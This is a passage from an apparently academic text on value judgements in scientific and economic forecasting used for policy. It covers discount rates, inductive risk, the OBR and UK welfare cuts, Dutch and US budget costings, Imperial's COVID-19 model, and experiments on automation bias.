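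Choices like this drove one of the best-known disputes in climate economics. In 2006 the Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, recommended deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale University wanted modest cuts at first and much sharper ones later. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts Stern's discount rate at 1.4 per cent and Nordhaus's baseline rate at 5.5 per cent. At 5.5 per cent, the €1 million loss is worth about €4,700 today, roughly a fiftieth of its value at Stern's rate.

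These rates combine several things. In the standard growth model that both economists use,

*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. *η* (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and *δ* (delta) is the rate at which we discount the welfare of later generations only because they live later. Stern set *δ* at 0.1 per cent, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and *η* at 1. With growth of 1.3 per cent, that gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Forecasters can estimate *g*, but *δ* is a moral judgement about how much later generations count, and *η* is partly a moral judgement about inequality.

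Nordhaus (2006) argues in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's recommendations "depend decisively" on the near-zero value of *δ*. In one of the Review's scenarios, average losses from climate change are below 1 per cent of world output in 2050, 2.9 per cent in 2100 and 13.8 per cent in 2200. The Review converts this path into an average loss of 14.4 per cent "now and forever", because losses in distant centuries dominate the sum at such a low rate. Nordhaus also imagines a newly discovered wrinkle in the climate system that will reduce output by 0.01 per cent each year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that Stern's method would justify spending 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it today. Nordhaus calls this absurd, although he thinks the Review is right about the direction of policy.

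Stern's case for a low *δ* is that a person's welfare should not count for less because of her date of birth. Nordhaus replies that other ethical views are possible. For example, each generation might owe the next only as much total capital as it inherited, or we might try to make the poorest generation as well off as possible. Since people will probably be richer in future, that last view would have us consume more now. He prefers rates that match the returns people earn in markets. He has a good point that *δ* and *η* cannot be picked independently if the model is to fit real saving and investment. But market returns reflect how people now alive trade off their own money, and people born in 2150 take no part in those trades. Using market returns to set how much their welfare counts is also an ethical choice. A finance ministry that applies one official rate to every project has made such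 a choice, even if its ministers have never discussed it.

### Inductive risk

Hydrologists who report a probability of 0.15 have already decided that their evidence for that figure is good enough to report. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this risk brings ethics into the core of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

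The barrier sum can be adapted to decisions about whether to accept a hypothesis. If *A* is the harm from wrongly accepting it and *R* the harm from wrongly rejecting it, we should accept it when its probability exceeds *A* / (*A* + *R*). If wrongly declaring a drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, we need to be more than 99 per cent sure that it is safe. If selling a bad batch of buckles is four times as bad as scrapping a good one, we need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the batch is good. Nobody can find these ratios by studying drugs or buckles. Scientists often rely on conventions instead, such as the 5 per cent significance level, at which an average of one in twenty tests gives a false alarm when there is nothing to find. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels.

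The philosopher Heather Douglas applied the argument to every stage of research, not only its conclusion. *Values and evidence* (Parker and Winsberg, 2017) explains her example of a study of whether a chemical causes cancer. Some tumours are hard to classify, and a researcher might count the doubtful ones as malignant because she thinks passing a dangerous chemical would be worse than banning a harmless one. Douglas's argument covers only cases where it is unclear which method would be more accurate, so it does not justify relabelling a plainly benign tumour to get the chemical banned.

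Both philosophers reject the *value-free ideal*, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Hardly anyone denies that values affect which topics scientists study. Douglas writes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers reacting to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s separated the discovery of ideas from their justification, and tried to keep only the justification free of values. The ideal also has the democratic purpose of keeping the choice of goals with elected institutions.

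One reply to Rudner is that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, traces this reply to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave officials to decide whether these are high enough to act on. But Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 0.15 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.15, so the scientist must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough.

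### Betz's reply: hedged and conditional findings

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that this problem disappears if scientists claim less. An adviser who is unsure of the 0.15 figure can give a range, run several models, or say only that a flood of a certain height is possible. She can also make the result conditional, by saying that the barrier is worth building if the town values the loss at €150 million but not if it values the loss at €100 million. The condition contains the value judgement, but the adviser does not endorse it. Betz notes that Douglas herself recommends such conditional findings.

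Douglas objects that even a statement of uncertainty may be wrong, and that deciding to ignore that possibility is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Anyone who doubted such a claim would have to doubt nearly everything else that policymakers take for granted.

His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from barely understanding a process to having a full probability distribution for a variable, and sets out what kind of statement suits each. If scientists know only whether rainfall will rise or fall, they should not say by how much.

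*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Steele makes a related argument about advisers in general in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. The IPCC uses a short list of terms, in which "likely" means a probability above 66 per cent and "more likely than not" means one above 50 per cent. A scientist who thinks the probability is between 60 and 75 per cent has to pick a term, and may consider which error would do more harm. Betz could tell her to pick the weaker term or to give the range. But weaker claims are less useful to a council that has to vote by Friday. Telling it that a barrier might fail, for example, doesn't help it decide, because any barrier might fail. Betz concedes that very careful advice might lead to worse decisions in some settings, and says that this needs more study.

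His method works well for the discount rate, the weights and the threshold for action, because these values are separate numbers and the adviser can show what happens when they change. In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) wants advisers to offer several policy packages, much as Bschir and Lohse's joint panel would, and to treat the social values behind each package as separate premises, without endorsing them.

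### Past priorities in complex models

Conditional advice requires the adviser to know which values went into the model. In large simulations, Parker and Winsberg argue, she often cannot know. Ideally, a scientist would work out the probability of a hypothesis *H* from the new evidence *e* and everything already known, *B*:

P(*H* | *e*, *B*)

Nobody can do this for the world's climate or a large river system. Instead, scientists calculate P(*H* | *e*, *B*′), where *B*′ leaves out some of what they know and replaces some with a simplified model. They choose simplifications based on what they most want to predict, which usually depends on what matters to the people who use or pay for the forecasts. With other priorities, they would have built a different model and arrived at a different probability from the same knowledge and evidence.

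Suppose modellers represented cloud formation crudely in 2005 because they had other priorities, and a colleague later adjusted the rainfall code to make up for the resulting errors. By 2015 everyone may want to represent clouds better, but replacing the old cloud code could make the whole model worse, because the rainfall code now depends on the old errors. Dozens of people make such choices over decades, and no one can say exactly how each affects today's results. So scientists cannot simply correct for them, as they could for a discount rate.

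When modellers choose which predictions to prioritise, some people may get worse information than others. If an African country relies on global forecasts from Europe and North America whose developers gave little priority to its rainfall, its people may get poorer warnings of floods and droughts. Such choices do not push results towards what the modellers would like to be true. A German weather agency that prioritises rainfall in Germany does not make its forecasts for Hamburg wetter or drier by doing so.

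Parker and Winsberg have not always agreed about how far values influence a model's results. Parker criticised an earlier version of Winsberg's argument for assuming that modellers' choices reflect values whenever the evidence does not settle them. Modellers may instead add one process before another simply because they already have the code for it. She also argued that coarse estimates are less sensitive to such choices than precise ones, which supports Betz. In an example from Parker and Winsberg's joint article, every model projection that the IPCC considered for one emissions scenario showed warming above 2°C by 2100, and the panel called that outcome "likely". It would probably have used the same word if only 96 per cent of the projections had shown it, so a slightly different set of models would not have changed the advice.

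Hedging therefore reduces the influence of past priorities but may not remove it, because the experts who judge what is plausible have often learned this from the same models. Agreement between several models is also limited reassurance, since their builders may have had similar priorities and taken the same shortcuts.

How serious this is depends on the model. Anyone with a calculator can redo the barrier sum with a different loss, and a risk score that adds up a few points is almost as easy to analyse. The public has a better chance of influencing the priorities of a climate model or a large economic simulation before the modellers write the code than afterwards. Winsberg and Harvard's *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* discusses public participation as one way to manage value judgements in modelling. If a model already exists, a minister can at least ask which results its builders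 tried hardest to get right, and be more cautious about the rest.

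## Case histories of budget forecasts and epidemic models

A forecast can leave a minister little choice even when she understands the priorities hidden in the model. How much choice she has often depends on rules and promises made before the forecast arrived. Budget forecasters in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States work under very different rules. When Imperial College London's epidemic model reached British ministers in March 2020, they had hardly any time to agree on rules.

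### How a forecast and a fiscal rule led to British welfare cuts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010. It uses a large model of the economy, but says that the model "does not drive the results". The three members of its Budget Responsibility Committee make the important judgements, such as how fast productivity will grow, and the model keeps those judgements consistent with one another. The members take full responsibility for the judgements in the foreword to the October 2026 *Economic and fiscal outlook* (OBR, 2026).

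Chancellors use these forecasts to check whether they are keeping their own promises. Rachel Reeves, who became chancellor in July 2024, adopted a "stability rule" under which taxes must cover day-to-day spending. As *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (Treasury Committee, 2026) sets out, the first year that counts is 2029–30. The margin by which the forecast meets the rule is known as *headroom*:

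headroom = forecast receipts − forecast day-to-day spending, both for 2029–30

In October 2024 the headroom was £9.9 billion. In her *Spring Statement 2025 speech* (2025), Reeves told MPs that it would have become a deficit of £4.1 billion without new measures, because borrowing costs had risen. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the OBR put this £14 billion change at about 1 per cent of a year's total tax and spending.

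A change of that size hardly affects the odds of meeting the rule. Suppose the errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £100 billion. A forecast surplus of £9.9 billion then means a 54 per cent chance of an actual surplus, and a forecast deficit of £4.1 billion means a 48 per cent chance. But the OBR has to judge whether the chance is better than 50 per cent, so it would judge that the government meets the rule under the first forecast and misses it under the second.

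The government had already announced that it would halve the health component of universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age, for new claimants. The Independent reported that the Department for Work and Pensions expected its welfare plans to save £5 billion, but that the OBR expected only £3.4 billion after counting extra spending elsewhere. Ministers looked for more cuts at the last minute and decided to freeze the health component after halving it. City AM's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) put the further benefit cuts at £500 million. Reeves also reduced departments' spending plans. A chart in *Not as safe as houses* (IFS, 2025), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research institute, shows the headroom falling from £9.9 billion and then returning to exactly £9.9 billion.

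In *Unsung Britain bears the brunt* (Resolution Foundation, 2025), the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, cited the government's own estimates that the benefit cuts would cost 3.2 million families an average of £1,720 and push 250,000 more people into poverty. The foundation agreed that Reeves had to balance the books, but its chief executive, Ruth Curtice, objected in *Chancellor right to balance the books* that two-thirds of the cuts would fall on low-to-middle income families. A longer freeze on tax thresholds would have spread the cost more widely.

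Paul Johnson (2025), who led the IFS at the time, thought in *Spring Statement 2025* that ministers could have defended the original welfare cuts without mentioning any fiscal rule. But he found it hard to see why halving and then freezing the health component was right if halving it alone had been right a week earlier. In Public Finance's *Spring Statement*, he also criticised a £1-a-week cut to the main rate of universal credit, which seemed intended only to restore the previous headroom.

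Ministers made some of these changes too late for the OBR to check them properly. City AM quotes the OBR's complaint that costings arrived "late and without sufficient detail". According to Curtice, the OBR could not assess major cuts to universal credit at all. The government therefore altered people's benefits to hit a precise figure, although the OBR, which was responsible for that figure, had not had time to work out the effects.

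Parliament could still reject the cuts. In July 2025 a rebellion by Labour MPs forced the government to drop its planned restrictions on the personal independence payment, a disability benefit. Those restrictions had accounted for most of the expected savings.

### The chancellor's own rule

The OBR's first two chairs, Robert Chote and Richard Hughes, deny that it forces chancellors to do anything. Chote told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that of about 55 fiscal councils around the world, only two produce binding forecasts, and the OBR is not one of them. A chancellor can reject the forecast and explain why, or accept it and either change the rule or admit that she will miss her target. Hughes blamed chancellors who leave themselves a tiny margin and then treat the rule as pass or fail. John Glen, a Conservative MP on the committee, put the average headroom between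 2010 and 2024 at £25 billion, two and a half times what Reeves had.

Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, compare the forecaster to a football referee. A referee's decision can settle a close match, but a team that minds this should play better. Tetlow, in *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests*, points to years of weak economic growth, which would have forced hard choices on any chancellor. She adds that the OBR was too optimistic about productivity for a long time. This made it easier for Reeves's predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, to cut National Insurance contributions, a tax on earnings, before the 2024 election.

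They are right about who was responsible. The council in the river town could not change the national grant rule that pushed it towards a barrier, whereas Reeves had written her own rule five months earlier. But once she had promised to keep it, breaking it could have been expensive. Curtice and colleagues cite research finding that effective fiscal rules with an independent monitor lower a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average. They calculate that this would be worth £37 billion to £55 billion a year to Britain. The calculation is very rough because it applies averages from many countries to one, but even a tenth of that benefit would exceed the £3.4 billion that the OBR expected from the welfare plans.

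But British governments often drop their fiscal rules. Hughes said that over the past ten years the average rule had lasted 1.8 years, and none had survived long enough for anyone to check it against the actual result. A chancellor who changed her rule in 2025 would have done what most of her recent predecessors did.

The forecast and the rule together largely determined how much money Reeves looked for, but not who would pay it, so she can't blame the OBR for her choice of benefits over tax thresholds.

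### What the OBR can score

The former chairs' evidence partly supports Merlo and Leung's worry that ministers favour policies whose effects the OBR can quantify. In 2022 the OBR explained more openly how it would decide whether a policy increased the economy's capacity to produce. Hughes recalled that the Treasury and other departments then overwhelmed it with proposals, most of which would have raised GDP by far less than 0.1 per cent after five years. The OBR found 19 measures that plausibly had some effect, but only six remained after it decided to ignore effects smaller than 0.1 per cent of GDP.

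Chote described a regular meeting at which Treasury officials presented the benefits they expected from new policies. In his ten years as chair, he could not recall them ever bringing a paper saying that an earlier policy was working less well than hoped. Officials clearly put effort into improving their policies' scores. It is much harder to show that ministers gave up a large and valuable reform because it would not score, since a reform that nobody proposes leaves few records.

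The five-year forecast also ends before many investments pay off. When the government raised public investment in 2024, the OBR assumed that each extra £1 would bring in 30p of private investment. It also published scenarios in which the £1 brought in £2 or drove out 50p, so readers could see how uncertain the assumption was. But even a very successful school or railway may add little to the economy within five years. Chote hoped that a confident minister would go ahead anyway. Chris Coghlan, a Liberal Democrat MP, doubted that this was so easy when an official forecast did not show the benefits.

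The law makes the forecasts harder to challenge. The OBR has to assume the government will do what it says, and its governing act forbids it to consider alternative policies. In March 2025 an opposition MP could not have asked it how much a longer freeze on tax thresholds would raise compared with the benefit cuts. The IFS or the Resolution Foundation could estimate that, but their figures would not count in judging whether the government met the fiscal rule. Parliament debated in 2014 whether the OBR should examine opposition parties' plans, and a Treasury review advised against it in 2015.

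The OBR must take stated policy at face value. Its central forecast therefore assumes that fuel duty will rise with inflation, which successive governments have announced but not carried out. The OBR also shows what happens without the rise. Governments also tend to set spending plans for later years and then exceed them. According to Hughes, this overspending explained all of the recent error in the OBR's borrowing forecasts for years four and five. The OBR has since gained the right to replace departments' spending plans with its own estimates.

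Hughes said that the OBR's forecasts had been more accurate than the Treasury's used to be over the first three years, but less accurate in the fourth and fifth. He pointed out, fairly, that the OBR had had to forecast through a pandemic and an energy crisis, which the Treasury of the early 2000s had not. The later years still matter because Reeves's rule applied to 2029–30, at the far end of the March 2025 forecast, so she was adjusting benefits to match the least reliable part of it. Under the rule as written, the target will eventually move to the third year.

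### One formal check a year

In her November 2025 Budget, Reeves more than doubled the headroom, to about £22 billion. The government also reduced the OBR's formal checks on the fiscal rules from two a year to one. The OBR still publishes two forecasts a year, so a spring forecast can show worse public finances without a formal finding that the chancellor has missed the rules.

The lack of a formal check in spring probably lowers the pressure to act in a hurry, but anyone can still work out the headroom by subtracting spending from receipts. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) itself reports how the headroom has changed "since Spring".

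The circumstances of the Budget of 28 October 2026 were close to those of March 2025. A conflict in the Middle East had pushed up interest rates, and the OBR expected the government to pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than it had forecast in the spring. The government, now with a new chancellor, let its headroom fall to £15 billion in 2029–30 rather than find cuts to restore it, and the Treasury wrote that "this is what a buffer is for".

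This supports Hughes's argument that the small margin, more than the forecast, caused the rush in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the later government also remembered the rebellion over welfare and faced high energy bills. The remaining buffer is still small relative to the risks around the forecast, according to the OBR's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026). Another change like the one in March 2025 would reduce it to £1 billion.

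The House of Commons Treasury Committee sided with the OBR in September 2026. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said in *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) that forecasts matter more when chancellors leave themselves very small margins, and that chancellors are responsible for this. The committee recommended an additional ten-year forecast, with no bearing on the fiscal rules, so that governments could show the later benefits of investment. Chote had told the committee that a chancellor once considered ten-year forecasts. He thought one obstacle was that governments were reluctant to set out their tax and spending policies that far ahead.

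Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that the committee was too lenient with the OBR. Forecast errors are random, he says, so a government that sets policy by the gap between a five-year forecast and a target will change policy at random too. Running costs are hard to cut quickly, so most of the cuts fall on investment, and stop-go investment is wasteful. A bigger margin would make these changes less frequent but would not fully answer his objection, because a chancellor willing to spend a surprise improvement in the forecast would still be basing spending on a forecast error.

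### Dutch parties send in their manifestos

The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) has costed parties' election manifestos since 1986. Each party describes its proposals in detail, and the CPB estimates their effects on the budget, the economy and household incomes. Voters can then compare the parties under the same assumptions before the election. British law prevents a similar arrangement, so voters there usually get an official costing only of the governing party's plans.

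Laura van Geest, a former director of the CPB, explained the system to the Treasury Committee in May 2026, in a later session of its *Oral evidence* (2026). Parties are not legally required to take part. Those that do must give far more detail than a normal manifesto contains, and the work takes months. She said a party can lose an election by doing badly in the exercise but hardly ever wins one by doing well.

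Some Dutch parties do not submit their manifestos to the CPB for scoring. The Party for the Animals has argued that the CPB's models reward economic growth but leave out the harm growth does to animals and nature. If the party is right, it could score well only by writing a manifesto for someone else's goals. Pieter Omtzigt, a former Christian Democrat who founded New Social Contract in 2023, had long complained that Dutch politicians trusted models too much. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom won the 2023 election without submitting its manifesto. So a party can refuse and survive, although a small party without Wilders's fame might find it harder to explain why it has no results in the CPB's table.

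The main benefit of having the CPB cost party plans may come after the vote. Dutch parties nearly always have to govern in coalitions, and van Geest said that they find compromises more easily when their plans have been costed. Only one party in the previous coalition had its plans costed. Most of the parties in the government formed after the October 2025 election did, and their talks went more smoothly. But two coalitions are not much evidence, and parties willing to submit their plans to the CPB may simply be more used to compromise.

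The CPB also influences what parties propose. Its *Promising policies* booklets list possible measures and their rough effects, for instance several tax changes that would encourage people to work. Van Geest considered the CPB quite influential in this way, and stressed that it has to include something for every type of party. The booklets give small parties research they could never afford, but they also make it tempting to pick from the list. She mentioned politicians who wanted to invest in education and asked why they got no growth points for it. She answered that the evidence on the size of the effect is very limited, and that this is no reason not to invest.

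For its most recent exercise, the CPB tried to discourage false precision by replacing decimals with arrows. Parties soon worked out that an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 was enough to earn an upward arrow. Decimals would have given them less to gain from reaching that threshold, but voters might have taken a difference of 0.1 seriously even though the likely error was far larger. Parties can design policies to improve their scores under either format.

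The Dutch also divide the official work differently from the British. The government must use the CPB's forecasts for growth, unemployment and interest rates, but can make its own forecast of the budget. If spending exceeds the agreed ceiling, a separate body, the Council of State, decides whether this is acceptable. The CPB therefore has a smaller role than the OBR in judging whether the government passes or fails. Curtice and colleagues also admire the CPB's openness. It publishes a forecast in spring and, in August, a draft of its forecast for the Budget, so people can discuss the numbers before ministers make their final decisions. British ministers see the corresponding forecast in private, and the public gets it on Budget day.

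Van Geest nonetheless advised against giving the OBR the job of costing manifestos. She had led an external review of the OBR, and people she consulted feared that the work would make it look partisan. Britain also rarely has coalition talks, where the costings would help.

### The US Senate picks its own baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills before the US Congress would cost. Congress set it up as a source of figures independent of the president, and it makes no policy recommendations. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director, told the same committee of British MPs that a senator had once said to a CBO director at a hearing, "You are not God." Elmendorf agreed, and when leaders of Congress asked him whether they could do something, he told them it was up to them.

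Many of the income tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent. The CBO normally compares tax bills with a "current law" baseline, which assumes that the tax cuts end and revenue rises, so extending them counts as a cost. Republican senators instead chose a "current policy" baseline, which assumes that the tax cuts continue, so extending them counts as costing nothing.

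In late June the CBO estimated that the Senate's bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law. Compared with the Senate's preferred baseline, the same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The difference of about $3.8 trillion comes entirely from the choice of baseline, since taxpayers would pay and the government would borrow the same amounts in both calculations.

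Republicans needed the lower figure because they were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. A reconciliation bill may not increase deficits beyond the years that the budget covers, usually ten. Measured against current law, permanent tax cuts would have broken that rule. Congress had avoided this problem in 2017 by giving many of that year's tax cuts an end date. Democrats objected that Republicans were changing the arithmetic to get around the rule. The Senate upheld the new baseline by 53 votes to 47, and the bill became law on 4 July.

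Republicans defended the change by arguing that the CBO's usual baseline made it harder to extend a tax cut than a spending programme. The baseline assumes that large spending programmes such as food stamps will continue even when the law that authorises them runs out, but that most temporary tax cuts will end. This difference is a good reason to reconsider the baseline rules in general, but a weaker reason to change them halfway through, for a bill that could not otherwise pass in the same form, after Congress had made the 2017 tax cuts look cheaper by scheduling them to expire.

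The CBO kept publishing its estimate based on current law, so senators, reporters and bond investors all knew the $3.3 trillion figure. The model didn't displace the Senate's decision. But politicians who can choose the baseline can claim a forecast's authority for the result they want. The senators could point to a calculation showing that the bill cut the deficit, so they didn't have to give a reason of their own, such as that lower taxes were worth $3.3 trillion of extra borrowing.

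### Imperial's report and the March 2020 lockdown

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report on how far measures such as school closures could limit deaths from COVID-19. Their model, which they had originally built for influenza, simulated individuals infecting each other at home, at school, at work and in the wider community.

The report assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic, and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. It also assumed that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. If nobody took precautions, the simulated epidemic infected 81 per cent of the population and killed about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting those who would die because hospitals were full.

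The headline figure does not depend much on the details of the simulation. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

which is not far from 510,000. Anyone who accepted the share infected and the death rate had to expect a catastrophe. The simulation was needed for a harder question, which was how much each measure would help. Here it relied on guesses about behaviour, for example that 70 per cent of people with symptoms would isolate at home and that half of their households would comply with quarantine.

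The report compared two strategies. *Mitigation* meant slowing the epidemic by isolating cases, quarantining their households and protecting older people. This might halve the deaths, but would still leave around 250,000 dead in Great Britain and need about eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. *Suppression* meant reducing contact among the whole population until the epidemic shrank, and keeping this up, perhaps on and off, until a vaccine arrived. The report concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy at that point. It acknowledged that suppression would do enormous social and economic harm, which the model did not include.

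That conclusion went beyond the model's output. The simulation could show that mitigation would overwhelm intensive care, but somebody had to judge that this was unacceptable and that the unmeasured harms of suppression were acceptable. Most people would probably have agreed with that judgement in March 2020.

On the day the report came out, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, asked people to avoid non-essential contact. Schools and pubs closed on 20 March, and he announced a lockdown on 23 March. The report may have hastened a decision the government was already moving towards, or mainly helped the government explain it, although newspapers soon credited Imperial with changing the government's mind and the dates fit that account. Ministers' scientific advisers had seen Imperial's results before publication, along with work by other modelling groups. Over the weekend of 14 and 15 March, Downing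 Street officials had concluded that hospitals would be overwhelmed under the existing plan. Italy had locked down on 9 March and Spain on 14 March, and people could see the danger in pictures from Italian hospitals without a model.

Scientists criticised the report on several grounds. Within days, Sunetra Gupta and colleagues at Oxford showed that the deaths so far were also compatible with a virus that had already infected much of the population and killed only a tiny fraction of those infected. Later evidence counted heavily against this, but in March there were few antibody tests to rule it out. Others criticised the old and poorly documented code, though an independent check later in the spring reproduced the report's main results. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues varied the model's inputs and found that a few of its 940 parameters accounted for most of the spread in predicted deaths.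 They recommended presenting the results as probabilities.

Imperial's figure of 510,000 deaths was for an epidemic in which nobody did anything in response, a scenario described in the report as unlikely. The common complaint that Imperial's prediction was wrong is therefore unfair. The figure served as a baseline, but it is a poor measure of what a lockdown achieves because nobody expected that scenario. The more useful comparison was with what people would have done without an order, since they were already staying at home before 23 March.

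### "Following the science" and the Covid-19 Inquiry

Ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science". The phrase made scientists look responsible for political decisions, a view with no support from the scientists or in law. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it had become a millstone round the scientists' necks. The phrase also left the public without ministers' own reasons for how they balanced deaths against schooling and jobs.

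The public inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett has examined this advice in detail. Its first report, published in July 2024, covered the years before the pandemic. It found that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options, and had not sufficiently challenged the advice they did receive. It also found that advisers had lacked the freedom to express dissent and that groupthink had been a problem.

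The second report, in November 2025, covered the main political decisions. It described the government's response as "too little, too late" and February 2020 as a lost month. It found that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had given high-quality advice at great speed, but that the government had limited the value of that advice by not stating clear objectives. Scientists who do not know whether ministers want to protect hospitals, minimise deaths or keep schools open have to guess which results to report. The inquiry's account hardly fits Habermas's technocracy, because the politicians had left the objectives unclear.

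The inquiry also criticised the idea of "behavioural fatigue", the worry that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. It found that the idea had no basis in behavioural science and had done damage. Unlike Imperial's figures, the idea had no equation or range that someone could test, yet it seems to have encouraged delay, so removing the models would not have left ministers with neutral advice.

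The report's most disputed finding is that a lockdown one week earlier, on 16 March, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, or 48 per cent of the total. This figure comes from a model based on the assumption that infections fell mainly because of the lockdown and would have fallen in the same way a week earlier. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and argued that fatal infections were probably already declining before lockdown began on 23 March. If so, the voluntary changes of the previous week reduced infections more than the inquiry's figure implies. Starting those changes earlier might still have saved many lives, and the inquiry itself thought that earlier, milder measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

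### Sequence, stated reasons and the missing comparison

The records behind these cases are unusually good. They show that the OBR rejected the £5 billion estimate before ministers deepened the cuts. They also preserve what people said at the time, so we can compare a chancellor's reasons with those of her critics. The Senate's vote on its baseline shows that politicians can overrule a forecaster when they control the rules.

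The fact that a decision followed a forecast is weak evidence that the forecast caused it. Reeves might have cut benefits in 2025 without the OBR's forecast, because higher interest costs would have worried any treasury. Johnson might have ordered a lockdown on the same day without Imperial's report. Ministers' own explanations do not settle the question either. A minister who says, then or in her memoirs, that the forecast left her no choice may be describing her situation or avoiding blame.

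Comparing countries is of limited help in judging the effect of costings. During the May 2026 hearing, the Labour MP John Grady noted that Dutch public debt was about 45 per cent of GDP and British debt about 100 per cent, and linked the difference to the Dutch habit of making parties face their choices before and after elections. The costings may well have helped, but the Netherlands also has coalition governments, spending ceilings and a different economic history, which could also explain its lower debt.

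Dated drafts can help historians judge whether a forecast caused a decision. It probably didn't if a cabinet paper written before the forecast already contains the decision, but it probably did if officials drew up three options and dropped two on the day they received the forecast. To find out how often advice changes decisions, however, researchers need to compare many similar decisions, some made with the advice and some without it.

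## Experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

Nobody can observe what would have happened in March 2020 without Imperial's report, but an experimenter can give the same case to hundreds of people, show the advice to a random half of them and compare the two groups' decisions. Because chance determines who sees the advice, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the advice. These experiments are less realistic than actual public decisions, since most participants are not officials and no real defendant or claimant depends on their answers.

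### Measuring over-reliance

Since following good advice is sensible, over-reliance shows up in mistakes, not in agreement. But people make some mistakes without any advice, so a fair measure is

over-reliance = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

where both groups judge the same cases. Suppose 100 caseworkers check a set of benefit claims without software and get 20 per cent of them wrong. Another 100 check the same claims with software that gives the wrong answer each time, and they get 35 per cent wrong. Over-reliance is then 15 percentage points, and a study that reported only the 35 per cent would make the problem look more than twice as large as it is. The same sum works for errors of omission if the "wrong advice" is the software's silence about a forged payslip.

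Now suppose a third group gets the same wrong answers from an experienced colleague and makes mistakes in 33 per cent of the claims. These caseworkers over-rely on the colleague by 13 points, so only 2 of the 15 points are due to the advice coming from a machine. Researchers call both the 15 points and the 2 points automation bias, which makes their results easy to confuse.

Over-reliance also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the software. If right answers from the software reduce mistakes to 10 per cent, and it is right about 90 per cent of claims, the overall error rate is

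0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 35 = 12.5 per cent

which is well below 20. In this example the software does harm only if it is right less than 60 per cent of the time. (The sum assumes that its mistakes are no more common on hard claims than on easy ones, which is generous.)

### Three Dutch studies of a teacher's contract

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a high school board that could keep only two of three teachers who had finished a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores had proved 95 per cent accurate.

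The written evaluations gave participants a reason to doubt the lowest score. The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, but the teacher with the 4 never had the worst evaluation. Hers was either mixed or the best of the three, so anyone who let her go was following the score despite the evaluations. The first two studies tested citizens, who can sit on such boards in the Netherlands, and the third tested civil servants.

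| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of their three studies. Among citizens, the differences between the algorithm and the consultants were small enough to be due to chance, even when they combined the two samples (11.1 against 10.5 per cent). The combined sample could only reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points or more, so a smaller one could still exist. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants.

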